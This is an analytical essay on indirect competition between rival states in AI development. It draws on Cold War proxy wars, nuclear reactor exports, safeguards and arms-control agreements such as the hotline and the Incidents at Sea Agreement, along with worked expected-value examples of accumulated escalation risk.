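# Proxy competition and indirect escalation between states in AI development

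## What indirect competition is and why rivals choose it

On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule restricting Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*, 2026). Three days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a warm summit in Shenzhen. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's published account of the talks mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

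Indirect competition means trying to gain on a rival state without openly attacking it, through money, trade, third parties or covert action. The United States and the Soviet Union competed this way during the Cold War, and the United States and China now do so over artificial intelligence (AI). Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want open conflict. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* cites the Shenzhen meeting as evidence that both leaders meant to keep the rivalry from becoming a confrontation that would hurt their own economies.

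### Proxies, probes and thresholds

A proxy is a state, firm or armed group that advances a sponsor's aims while the sponsor stays in the background. A probe is a limited, reversible move that tests how a rival will respond, such as a patrol that turns back or a licence requirement that officials can lift the next month. The prober is looking for the threshold, the point beyond which it expects the rival to answer with open force or a major reprisal. Governments rarely publish their thresholds, and some probably do not know their own.

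In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought above Kargil, in Kashmir. An Indian government committee later asked whether the tests had ruled out a major conventional war. It answered that they possibly had not, but only up to a threshold, and that Pakistan had exploited the margin below it. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* quotes the committee's question and answer. In a technology contest, the threshold may not be military. China has suspended some of its export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics, and The Straits Times reports that reimposing them would end China's trade truce with the United States.

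Strategists call it vertical escalation when a side uses more force, and horizontal escalation when it extends a conflict to more places. The Heritage Foundation (2026) describes a war game that included both. The Chinese side struck US bases, asked Russia for more bomber patrols near Alaska and sought the mobilisation of North Korean forces. The American side moved nuclear-capable aircraft to South Korea and Japan, but limited its strikes to targets connected with the invasion and so "avoided vertical escalation".

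All of that happened inside an open war. In indirect escalation, by contrast, a contest grows by adding places, instruments or third parties while both sides still avoid open confrontation. Suppose one government restricts chips, the other restricts minerals in reply, and both then press a third country to take sides.

### What states compete for in AI

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, divides what states compete for into layers, each dependent on the one below. Chips are the bottom layer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes an estimated 92% of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies almost all the machines that print circuits onto silicon. China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth refining. Chips in data centres provide compute, the processing power for training and running AI. By Späth's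 figures, the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union about 5%.

Building a frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable of its time, takes enough compute and people who know how to do it. Some estimates put the number of such people below 1,000 worldwide. Späth estimates that training one takes about a decade, so hiring existing researchers is much faster than training new ones. Developers also compete for users, who bring revenue and whose use of a product generates data for training the next one. This data matters more now that developers have used up most of the public data.

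Companies owned 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, and they own all the leading models. This is largely because of how much they spend. China's four largest internet companies have committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027, and American firms have offered individual researchers multi-year contracts worth around $100 million. A government that wants to gain on a rival in AI therefore works mostly through companies, its own or another country's. It can't simply order most of them to share its aims, but it can subsidise them, court them or restrict them with export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or services abroad.

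### Why smaller contests can become safer to start

The stability–instability paradox is the classic explanation for why nuclear-armed rivals do not attack each other openly, even for valuable prizes. When all-out war is too destructive for either side, smaller contests can become safer to start, because each side expects the other to stop well short of catastrophe. Scholars usually trace the idea to a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", which sets out the logic without using the name. Krepon finds it earlier, in 1954, when the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart wrote that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely.

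Kroenig and Trager (2015) modeled the argument as a game between two nuclear-armed states in a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. Each state first decides whether to start a conventional war. A dissatisfied state finds war attractive if its chance of winning, minus its losses from fighting, is worth more than its current share of whatever is in dispute. If war begins, both states then decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

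If one of two nuclear-armed rivals can destroy most of the other's arsenal by striking first, it has a reason to strike, and the weaker state, seeing this, has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. Both can foresee that any conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither challenges the status quo. If both arsenals can survive a first strike, neither state gains by launching one. A conventional war can then stay conventional, and a state with enough to gain will fight it.

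The logic does not hold everywhere. Kroenig and Trager describe a variant in which nuclear war starts by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse. In that variant, the danger can restrain the state with the stronger conventional army and embolden the weaker one. They cite the political scientist Paul Kapur, who argued in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the paradox encouraged US–Soviet violence but does not explain the conflict in South Asia.

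The disagreement has practical consequences. If small conflicts arise because the top level of conflict is safe, making it safer will cause more of them. If they arise because a weaker state uses the danger of escalation to shield itself from retaliation, making the top level safer should reduce them.

Geography also affects how likely war is. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) found that limited war is more likely in the seas of East Asia than a land war was in Cold War Europe. In *The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, they warned that talk of a new Cold War is falsely reassuring, because the old one ended without the superpowers fighting each other.

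These writers are all concerned with armed conflict, so their reasoning doesn't apply directly to chips and models. The situations are similar in that the United States and China each have a great deal to lose from a rupture, in trade as well as in war. But trade reprisals can be of any size, and there is no obvious line between a tolerable one and a ruinous one, as there is between using a nuclear weapon and not using one. A state that relies on its rival to stop in time is therefore relying on a less clear limit.

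### What a sponsor gains from a proxy, and what it gives up

A state can stay below a threshold by having a proxy act for it. This often lets the sponsor commit less, since it supplies money or equipment while the proxy supplies the people who take the risks. A proxy may also have access that the sponsor lacks. A local militia knows the terrain, and a trading company in a third country can buy goods that a seller would refuse to sell to the sponsor. The sponsor can also deny involvement, which gives a rival that would rather not retaliate an excuse not to, even if it doesn't believe the denial.

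Using a proxy gives the sponsor less control, because the proxy has its own aims, which may go well beyond the sponsor's or persist after the sponsor loses interest. Krepon notes that Pakistan's active support for militancy in Kashmir coincided with its covert acquisition of nuclear capabilities, which fits the paradox. But Krepon also attributes India's difficulties there to poor governance and local grievances, and people with such grievances do not stop when a foreign sponsor has got what it wanted.

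The sponsor also loses information, because it relies on the proxy for much of what it knows, and the proxy has strong reasons to overstate its successes and keep quiet about its mistakes. Closer supervision would help, but it leaves records and contacts that a rival can find. I know of no arrangement that gives a government both deniability and reliable information.

A government faces a milder form of this problem with firms that are not its proxies. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting controlled chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, to buyers with no licence to have them. Although the government wrote the rules, Nvidia knew who had bought the chips. According to ETV Bharat, the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed.

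### An invented example of accumulated risk

In an invented example, an open attack would gain a state 10 units of whatever it values, but it carries a 30% chance of a war that would lose it 100 units. The attack's expected value, the average result over many repetitions, is 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20. An indirect move gains only 3 units but carries a 2% chance of the same war, so its expected value is 3 − 0.02 × 100 = +1. A state that goes by these averages will reject the attack and make the indirect move. It will make another the next month, when it faces the same choice.

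The risks add up, though. Each move has a 98% chance of passing without war. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten moves all pass is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one war. By the eighteenth move that chance is above 30%, the level of risk that made the open attack look reckless, even though no single move looked riskier than the one before.

Suppose instead that each indirect move carried a 4% risk of war. Its value would be −1, so the state would make no such moves and they would cause no war. Halving the risk of each move raises the total risk from zero to 18%, because the state then makes ten of them. This is worse than the stability–instability paradox, in which small contests multiply but the top level of conflict stays safe.

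The example leaves out a great deal, starting with the rival's reply. If every gain comes at the rival's expense, a move worth +1 to the state making it costs the other side 5, which is the 3 it loses plus 2 for its share of the war risk. If each side moves once, both end up 4 worse off than if neither had moved. If each makes ten moves, the chance of at least one war is about 33%, but neither government would see that in its own calculations.

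The calculation also leaves out learning, which can make later moves safer or more dangerous. A scare can lead rivals to adopt safeguards. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers had agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and India and Pakistan agreed to improve their own hotlines in 2004, after Kargil and a long military standoff in 2002. But a state that gets away with nine probes may also conclude that the threshold is further off than it is, while its rival has been losing patience. Krepon thinks the early years of a nuclear rivalry are the most dangerous, when communication is unreliable and each side can see little of the other's forces. Governments also have to estimate the figure assumed here to be 2%, and at 3% the indirect move is worth nothing.

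### Whether the contest is a race

A larger prize also favors an open attack. At the same 30% risk of war, an open attack has a higher expected payoff than the indirect move once it gains more than 31. Some people expect advanced AI to be worth far more than that to whoever builds it first.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a dominance doctrine, whose adherents expect AI systems eventually to do most of the work of AI research. A small lead would then grow, since the better system would also do research faster, and the leader could use its advantage to build weapons and defences that neutralise every opponent with little effort. The argument depends on each of these steps and on the leader keeping control of its AI. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept much of this forecast but expect humanity to lose control of AI, in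 which case the winner gains nothing. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work without giving any state the means to prevail over all others.

Späth argues that only the United States and China are in a real race, where second place is a loss that compounds, while everyone else competes over the terms on which they depend on the two leaders. Most governments do not need a frontier model and can adapt an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Open-weight models have recently caught up with the best closed models within three to six months, partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Many of these governments are those of partner countries, which are third countries that host, buy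 or receive AI technology from one or both rivals.

If followers catch up within months, second place looks more like a delay than a defeat. Späth's race between the two leaders makes sense only if followers eventually stop catching up, which Späth allows may happen, or if a lead of a few months is enough to do something irreversible.

Others doubt the race story because of who promotes it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents that used the phrase "AI cold war", which overlaps heavily with "AI arms race". Critics in that literature say large American technology firms invoke China to fend off regulation and, together with defence and security officials, to obtain public money. One scholar says China's central government promotes the narrative there to mobilise local governments, companies and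 the public. The critics also cite the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, supposed Soviet leads that turned out to be fictional.

People with an interest in a claim can still be right about it. He and Heeks also present the other side's case, which is that most AI has both civilian and military uses, that it spreads more easily than missiles do, and that states and defence contractors are investing heavily in it. Some of the evidence for exaggeration is also dated. One comparison in the review lists 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China, but it predates DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that matched some leading American ones in early 2025.

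The belief that AI development is a race for a decisive prize can affect the contest even where it is wrong. A government that holds this belief will value winning more highly and accept more risk to win, and a rival that sees this has reason to do the same. The government will also find it harder to accept safety rules (laws, standards and agreements meant to reduce serious harm from AI) if it thinks they might make it lose the lead. Belief in a race has not ruled out talk of such rules. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, three days after the chip rule, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

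## Proxy wars and probes during the Cold War, 1947–1991

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than forty years but never declared war on each other. Only the United States had nuclear weapons until the first Soviet test in August 1949, so the stability–instability paradox could not have applied to their first major crisis, over Berlin in 1948. Moscow was already probing then, but it stopped short of open force.

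### Berlin and the testing of a commitment

After the Second World War the United States, Britain and France occupied the western part of Berlin, about 160 kilometres inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In April 1948 Soviet officials began demanding to inspect Western military trains. The Americans flew supplies to their garrison instead, and the Soviets eased off somewhat. On 24 June, after the Western powers introduced a new currency in their sectors, Soviet forces cut the road, rail and canal routes to more than two million West Berliners, blaming technical difficulties.

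General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send an armed convoy, which would have had to shoot its way past any roadblock or turn back. President Harry Truman chose an airlift instead, which left the Soviets to decide whether to fire first. Their pilots harassed the transport planes but never shot one down. Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949.

In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin and said that otherwise East Germany would get control of the access routes. The deadline passed during talks. Khrushchev set another in June 1961, and President John F. Kennedy answered with a military build-up and a speech promising to defend West Berlin. On 13 August East German forces closed the border inside the city and began building the Berlin Wall. The wall stopped an exodus in which more than 2.5 million people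 had left East Germany, but it did not block Western access, and Western troops did not try to tear it down. In October, after East German guards demanded papers from an American official, Soviet and American tanks faced each other at a crossing for about sixteen hours, until Kennedy and Khrushchev privately arranged for both sides to pull back.

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why such moves are hard to answer. In his example, a child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with both feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems to the parents to deserve punishment. A state can test a rival's commitment the same way, starting with an intrusion too small to provoke a response and gradually expanding it.

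Suppose a defender values a position at 100 and would lose 20 by fighting for it. The defender would fight to keep the whole position. But if a rival takes it in twenty slices worth 5 each, the defender would lose more by fighting over any one slice than the slice is worth. Resisting the first makes sense only if it will deter the rival from taking the rest.

One remedy Schelling discussed was to make the response close to automatic. The few thousand American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but they would have died in one, and no president could easily have stayed out of the war after that. This approach works well against a seizure of the city, but much less well against a minor probe such as a demand to see an official's papers.

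In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), Alexander George and Richard Smoke sorted challenges by what the challenger believes about the defender's commitment. A challenger that sees no commitment tries a fait accompli, seizing what it wants before the defender can change its mind, as North Korea tried when it invaded the South in June 1950. If the commitment looks uncertain, the challenger makes a limited probe, starting a small crisis that it can call off. If the commitment looks firm but the defender seems to have no good way to act on it, the challenger applies controlled pressure and waits for the defender's position to worsen.

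All three arguably occurred in Berlin. The train inspections of April 1948 look like a limited probe and the blockade like controlled pressure. The border closure of 1961 was a fait accompli, on territory Kennedy had not promised to defend. But sorting moves by belief requires knowing what Stalin or Khrushchev believed, and most of that evidence emerged decades later. The scheme also assumes a single challenger, yet East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, had pressed Khrushchev for years over Berlin. The historian Hope Harrison found in Soviet and East German archives that Ulbricht's guards went further in October 1961 than Moscow wanted.

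### An air war that both sides hid

Soviet and American pilots fought each other in Korea. In August 1950 the Soviet Union secretly moved MiG-15 jets to Antung, on the Chinese side of the Korean border, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*. The jets flew their first combat missions over North Korea in early November, with North Korean or Chinese markings. By 1952 the Soviet air corps had 26,000 people. Its pilots wore Chinese uniforms and carried Chinese papers, according to Military Wiki's *64th Fighter Aviation Corps*.

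Pilots also had orders to speak Korean over the radio. Few knew any, so they carried a small tablet with common Korean messages spelled out in Cyrillic. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, this proved hopeless in a dogfight, and commanders gradually relaxed the disguise. To prevent their capture, pilots were still confined to communist-held territory and barred from the Yellow Sea.

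An estimated 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles in the Korean War, and they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft, though American records attribute far fewer losses to air combat. American intelligence quickly detected the Soviet crews, but the US government did not publicize their presence. Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later said that publicity would have led Americans to expect the government to do something about it. According to Lawfare, the US government kept the secret until it declassified intelligence documents half a century later. Soviet publications had by then been describing the operation for years.

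The political scientist Austin Carson explained in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) why a major power might keep quiet about a rival's covert intervention, and he extended the explanation to other wars in the book *Secret Wars* (2018). A government that intervenes covertly usually can't hide this from a rival major power, which must then decide whether to expose it. Exposure encourages hawks at home to demand retaliation, and it also shows the intervener that the rival doesn't much care about keeping the war limited. Silence makes it easier for both governments to hold back. Carson calls this collusion, although it is mostly tacit. Even after newspapers have reported an intervention, the intervener can still signal that it wants to keep the war limited by refusing to officially acknowledge its role.

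*Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) collects three reviews of Carson's book and Carson's reply. One reviewer, John Schuessler, reports that Carson's theory is right about both the outcome and the reasoning behind it in 12 of 16 interventions, drawn from the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. That is a good score, but Carson did the scoring, and records of secret wars are patchy, especially for authoritarian governments.

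Schuessler also argues that rivals hid these wars largely because the stakes were moderate and they could accept losing. If so, the same restraint would not hold in a war over Taiwan. Dan Reiter points to military need, noting that China could not have saved North Korea in late 1950 with a force small enough to hide, so it sent a huge one and called the soldiers volunteers. Jessica Weeks asks whether some leaders are both more willing to take risks and better able to keep secrets, in which case the danger of escalation would not be the cause of the secrecy. Carson replies that this danger depends on opponents and third parties as well as the leader.

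One drawback of collusion is that an intervener runs less risk when it expects its rival to keep quiet, so it may intervene more readily, as Carson said in E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson* (2019). Carson suggested that governments might also keep quiet about each other's trade violations to avoid losing control of a dispute. The silence about chips at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 may have served a similar purpose, although the American chip rule was public.

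### Sponsorship that grew in Afghanistan and Angola

In July 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved less than $1 million in non-lethal aid for Afghans fighting their country's communist government. Soviet troops invaded in December, and within weeks the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was supplying weapons. It bought Soviet-designed arms from countries such as Egypt and China so that captured weapons would not reveal American involvement. Saudi Arabia matched the American funding. Pakistan's intelligence service delivered the weapons and decided who got them. Pakistan's ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, wanted to keep up pressure on the Soviets without letting the conflict escalate too far, because Pakistan was the country within reach of Soviet reprisals.

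American funding for the Afghan fighters grew from tens of millions of dollars a year to about $630 million in 1987. In March 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive that changed the aim from inflicting losses on the Soviet occupiers to driving them out. In September 1986 Afghan fighters began shooting down helicopters with Stingers, American-made anti-aircraft missiles that nobody could pass off as Egyptian or Chinese. Soviet and Afghan government aircraft struck across the Pakistani border, and Afghan agents planted bombs in Pakistani cities, but Moscow never openly went to war with Pakistan. The sponsors had added money, suppliers and weapons for seven years, and no reprisal had been serious enough to stop them from adding more.

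Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. It is unclear whether the larger programme caused the withdrawal, since the Soviet leadership was already discussing it in 1985 and set itself a two-year limit in November 1986, only weeks after the first Stingers arrived. Some of the programme's harmful effects came later. Pakistan had steered much of the aid to Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an Islamist commander hostile to the United States, and from 1992 the victorious factions fought one another for Kabul. The CIA spent years trying to buy back unused Stingers.

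A state can be blamed for a decision that its supposed proxy made independently, as the Soviet Union was when Cuba intervened in Angola. As Portugal gave up the colony in 1975, three movements were fighting for control. The United States covertly backed two of them, and South Africa invaded to help them. In November Cuba sent combat troops to save the third, which the Soviet Union had been arming. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who worked in Cuban archives, found that Fidel Castro made this decision without asking Moscow, which later helped with transport and weapons. American officials nevertheless treated the Cubans as a Soviet proxy force, and the episode did lasting damage to US–Soviet relations.

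### What the counts of conflicts found

Case studies can't settle whether nuclear weapons caused this kind of fighting, since scholars tend to study the wars that fit the idea. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) instead counts conflicts across many pairs of states, comparing pairs in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Militarised disputes and war were both more likely when only one state had them. When both did, the odds of war fell steeply, but states took more risks in lower-intensity disputes. Rauchhaus took this as support for the stability–instability paradox.

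Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-ran Rauchhaus's analysis with the original data and code. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) reports that the earlier results implied two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the inflated figure to a computational error. Such errors are easy to make because wars between nuclear-armed states are so rare. If the data contain no such wars, a standard model can keep improving its fit by pushing the estimated odds of war closer to zero.

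Bell and Miller used methods they considered more suitable and found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. They were also no more likely to clash at low levels, after accounting for how much each pair had fought before both had the bomb. Nuclear-armed states did have more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones. Bell and Miller think this is because states that acquire nuclear weapons develop wider interests and so come into conflict with new opponents. They also note that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other, such as distance and the harm any war between great powers would do.

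*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), which examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000, falls somewhere between these two results. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained about turning to violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, argue that most of the pairs of states in such datasets provide no evidence about the paradox. Tanzania and Turkey would be unlikely to fight with or without nuclear weapons, yet a pooled analysis gives them the same weight as India and Pakistan. Between 1954 and 2010, the average level of conflict, on a scale where the highest recorded value was 7, was 0.01 for pairs with no nuclear weapons, 0.04 for pairs with one nuclear-armed state and 0.25 for pairs with two. This increase is weaker evidence for the paradox than it appears, because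 the last group contained only 44 pairs, and 25 of them, including Britain and France, had no conflict at all, while India and Pakistan averaged 3.54.

Bailo and Goldsmith instead studied three hostile pairs of states: India–Pakistan, China–India and North Korea–United States. For each, they used a weighted mix of other pairs to estimate how much conflict to expect without nuclear weapons, then compared that estimate with the real pair's conflict after both states had the bomb. Only one of the three pairs behaved as the paradox predicts.

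None of these counts was designed to capture wars like the air war over Korea. Carson notes that standard datasets misrecord who fought in some wars because they missed covert participants. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, attribute the mixed results of earlier studies partly to such gaps. They added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in it. This result fits the Cold War much better than a finding of no effect, and it is the most relevant of these results to a contest over AI.

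Nuclear-armed states may also sponsor more proxies because they include the states with the most money, the largest intelligence services and interests on several continents. Such states would probably sponsor more proxies even without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had both backed foreign parties and armed movements before either had the bomb.

The United States preferred covert methods for overthrowing governments during the Cold War, but most of its covert attempts failed. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt US attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, according to the Modern War Institute. O'Rourke told the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that each covert case needed at least three primary sources, and that 25 of them brought US-backed forces to power while 39 failed. That is a success rate of 39%, where success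 means only that the new government took office. *Covert Wars, To What End?*, published by War on the Rocks, reports her finding that most of the operations did not stay covert.

O'Rourke doesn't claim to have found every operation, and the count probably misses some. Those may well be the ones that stayed secret, so the true rate of exposure could be lower. Even so, it is hard to see how policymakers could have expected secrecy to last. They may have cared more about being able to deny involvement at the time, which would fit Carson's argument. A failed operation could also contribute to a larger crisis. In April 1961, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and lost within three days. The invasion pushed Cuba closer to the Soviet Union and helped bring on the missile crisis of October 1962.

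### What restrained the contest

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to encode, send and translate, so both sides resorted to public broadcasts, which were faster. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a teleprinter link. It committed neither side to anything, so both gave up little by agreeing to it. In the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Americans used it to explain why their aircraft were taking off in the Mediterranean, before Soviet commanders could draw the wrong conclusion.

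The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which followed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear of fallout had been growing since before negotiations began in 1958, and the crisis added to the pressure for a treaty. The two sides could not agree on inspections for a ban on all tests. Underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, and the Americans wanted about seven site visits a year while the Soviets offered three. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory, so a ban on those needed no inspectors. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before.

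During the 1960s, the American and Soviet navies shadowed, buzzed and sometimes rammed each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met privately every year to review complaints.

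Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s, according to a commonly cited comparison based on US Navy figures. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the 1972 agreement, because relations had improved by then for other reasons. But the number was still lower in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again. The annual meetings also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped. The agreement didn't limit either fleet, and following it protected each navy's own sailors. It didn't end deliberate probing. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American ships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage.

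The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, went much further on paper. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspections. President Richard Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969, partly because officials thought such weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear ones. Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons work inside civilian drug and vaccine research. The secret Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some who worked in it said later that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they had little reason to think otherwise.

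In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a laboratory leak but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union went on violating the treaty banning biological weapons on an enormous scale for another decade. The proof came largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then protested privately and kept the matter out of the news, partly to protect Mikhail Gorbachev and the ongoing arms control talks. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

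## Nuclear exports and technology embargoes, 1949–1994

The United States and the Soviet Union also competed by selling some technologies and withholding others. Both offered nuclear reactors to countries they hoped to win over. From 1949, the United States and its allies ran an embargo to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Neither superpower could control these technologies alone, because firms in Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan sold much of the same equipment.

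### Reactors for friends and waverers

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States declassified much of its reactor research and offered nuclear help to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to help pay for research reactors abroad, though only in "free nations", according to *Atomic Plan of Eisenhower*, a newspaper report of the speech.

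The Soviet Union started a similar programme. It did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy, as David Holloway explained in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), and it backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether a buyer is using nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was supposed to run them.

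*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) draws on archives in several countries to show how India used this rivalry to get better terms. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had a deal with the Soviets, and later volunteered details of what Moscow could provide. Washington responded by offering better financing and technology. According to *The Soviet Union and the Atom*, India seems to have rejected the Soviet terms in the 1950s, so the possibility of a Soviet deal was enough to improve the American one. India also played Britain against France, and got a better reactor design from the British than the French had offered.

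The most important reactor, CIRUS, came to India from Canada in a deal completed in 1956. It cost about $17 million, of which Canadian foreign aid covered $9.5 million, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run, and India agreed to use the water for peaceful purposes, according to Schneider's 1974 State Department cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*. CIRUS came with no international inspections, partly because the IAEA did not yet exist.

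A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium chemically for use in new fuel or in a bomb. An American firm helped design India's first reprocessing plant, which produced plutonium in 1964. The other way to make material for a bomb is to enrich uranium, which raises the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

American officials wanted stricter controls but feared that the Soviets would undercut them. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a progress report to the National Security Council in late 1960, mentioned reports that Moscow would offer India a large power reactor on easy credit with "no strings attached". The fear may have been exaggerated. Hungarian diplomatic records from the 1960s to the 1980s suggest that Moscow was careful to sell India only safeguarded technology, according to the National Security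 Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its 1956 promise. The State Department had warned India in 1970 that it did not accept this reading, because nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation and, as David Martin recounts, ended it in May 1976 after talks on stricter safeguards failed. The Soviet Union had privately discouraged the test, but afterwards it did not criticise India and provided supplies that Canada now withheld.

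### Safeguards as a selling point

A hypothetical example shows why suppliers found it hard to insist on inspections. Two suppliers compete for a sale worth 10, and the buyer prefers whichever demands weaker inspections. If both demand strict inspections, each has an even chance of the sale, worth 5 on average. If only one relaxes its demands, it wins the sale, but the added risk of another nuclear-armed state leaves each supplier worse off by 4, so the seller ends up with 6 and its competitor with −4. If both relax, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. Each supplier does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither relaxed.

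In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. American firms had also wanted to sell Brazil reactors, but their government would not let them include the technology for making fuel. West Germany required inspections of what it sold, but not of Brazil's other nuclear facilities. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open all their nuclear material to inspection. Brazil's armed forces later ran a separate enrichment programme that inspectors could not visit. Brazil has completed only one of the eight reactors.

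France planned to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, wanted at least the option of a bomb after President Richard Nixon began reducing American forces in Asia. The United States first proposed a reprocessing centre shared by several countries as an alternative to the French plant. When the South Koreans saw this as a chance to play suppliers off against each other, Washington turned to the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw if someone compensated it, Canada threatened to withhold a reactor, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976.

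Pakistan was harder to stop. France told it in March 1977 that the sale would not go ahead (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*), but by then Pakistan was pursuing enrichment. The engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied it with the European firm URENCO's designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and was buying parts from URENCO's suppliers.

Gheorghe credits the new group of nuclear suppliers with restricting South Korea's options. But most of the measures that worked were American pressure on individual governments, and South Korea was unusually exposed to it because it relied on the United States for troops and loans. Cleary reviewed the Brazilian, South Korean, Pakistani and Iranian cases in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* and concluded that optimism about America's power to dissuade was misplaced.

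### The suppliers' group and its missing rule

After India's test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger quietly invited the main exporters to agree on common terms. Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

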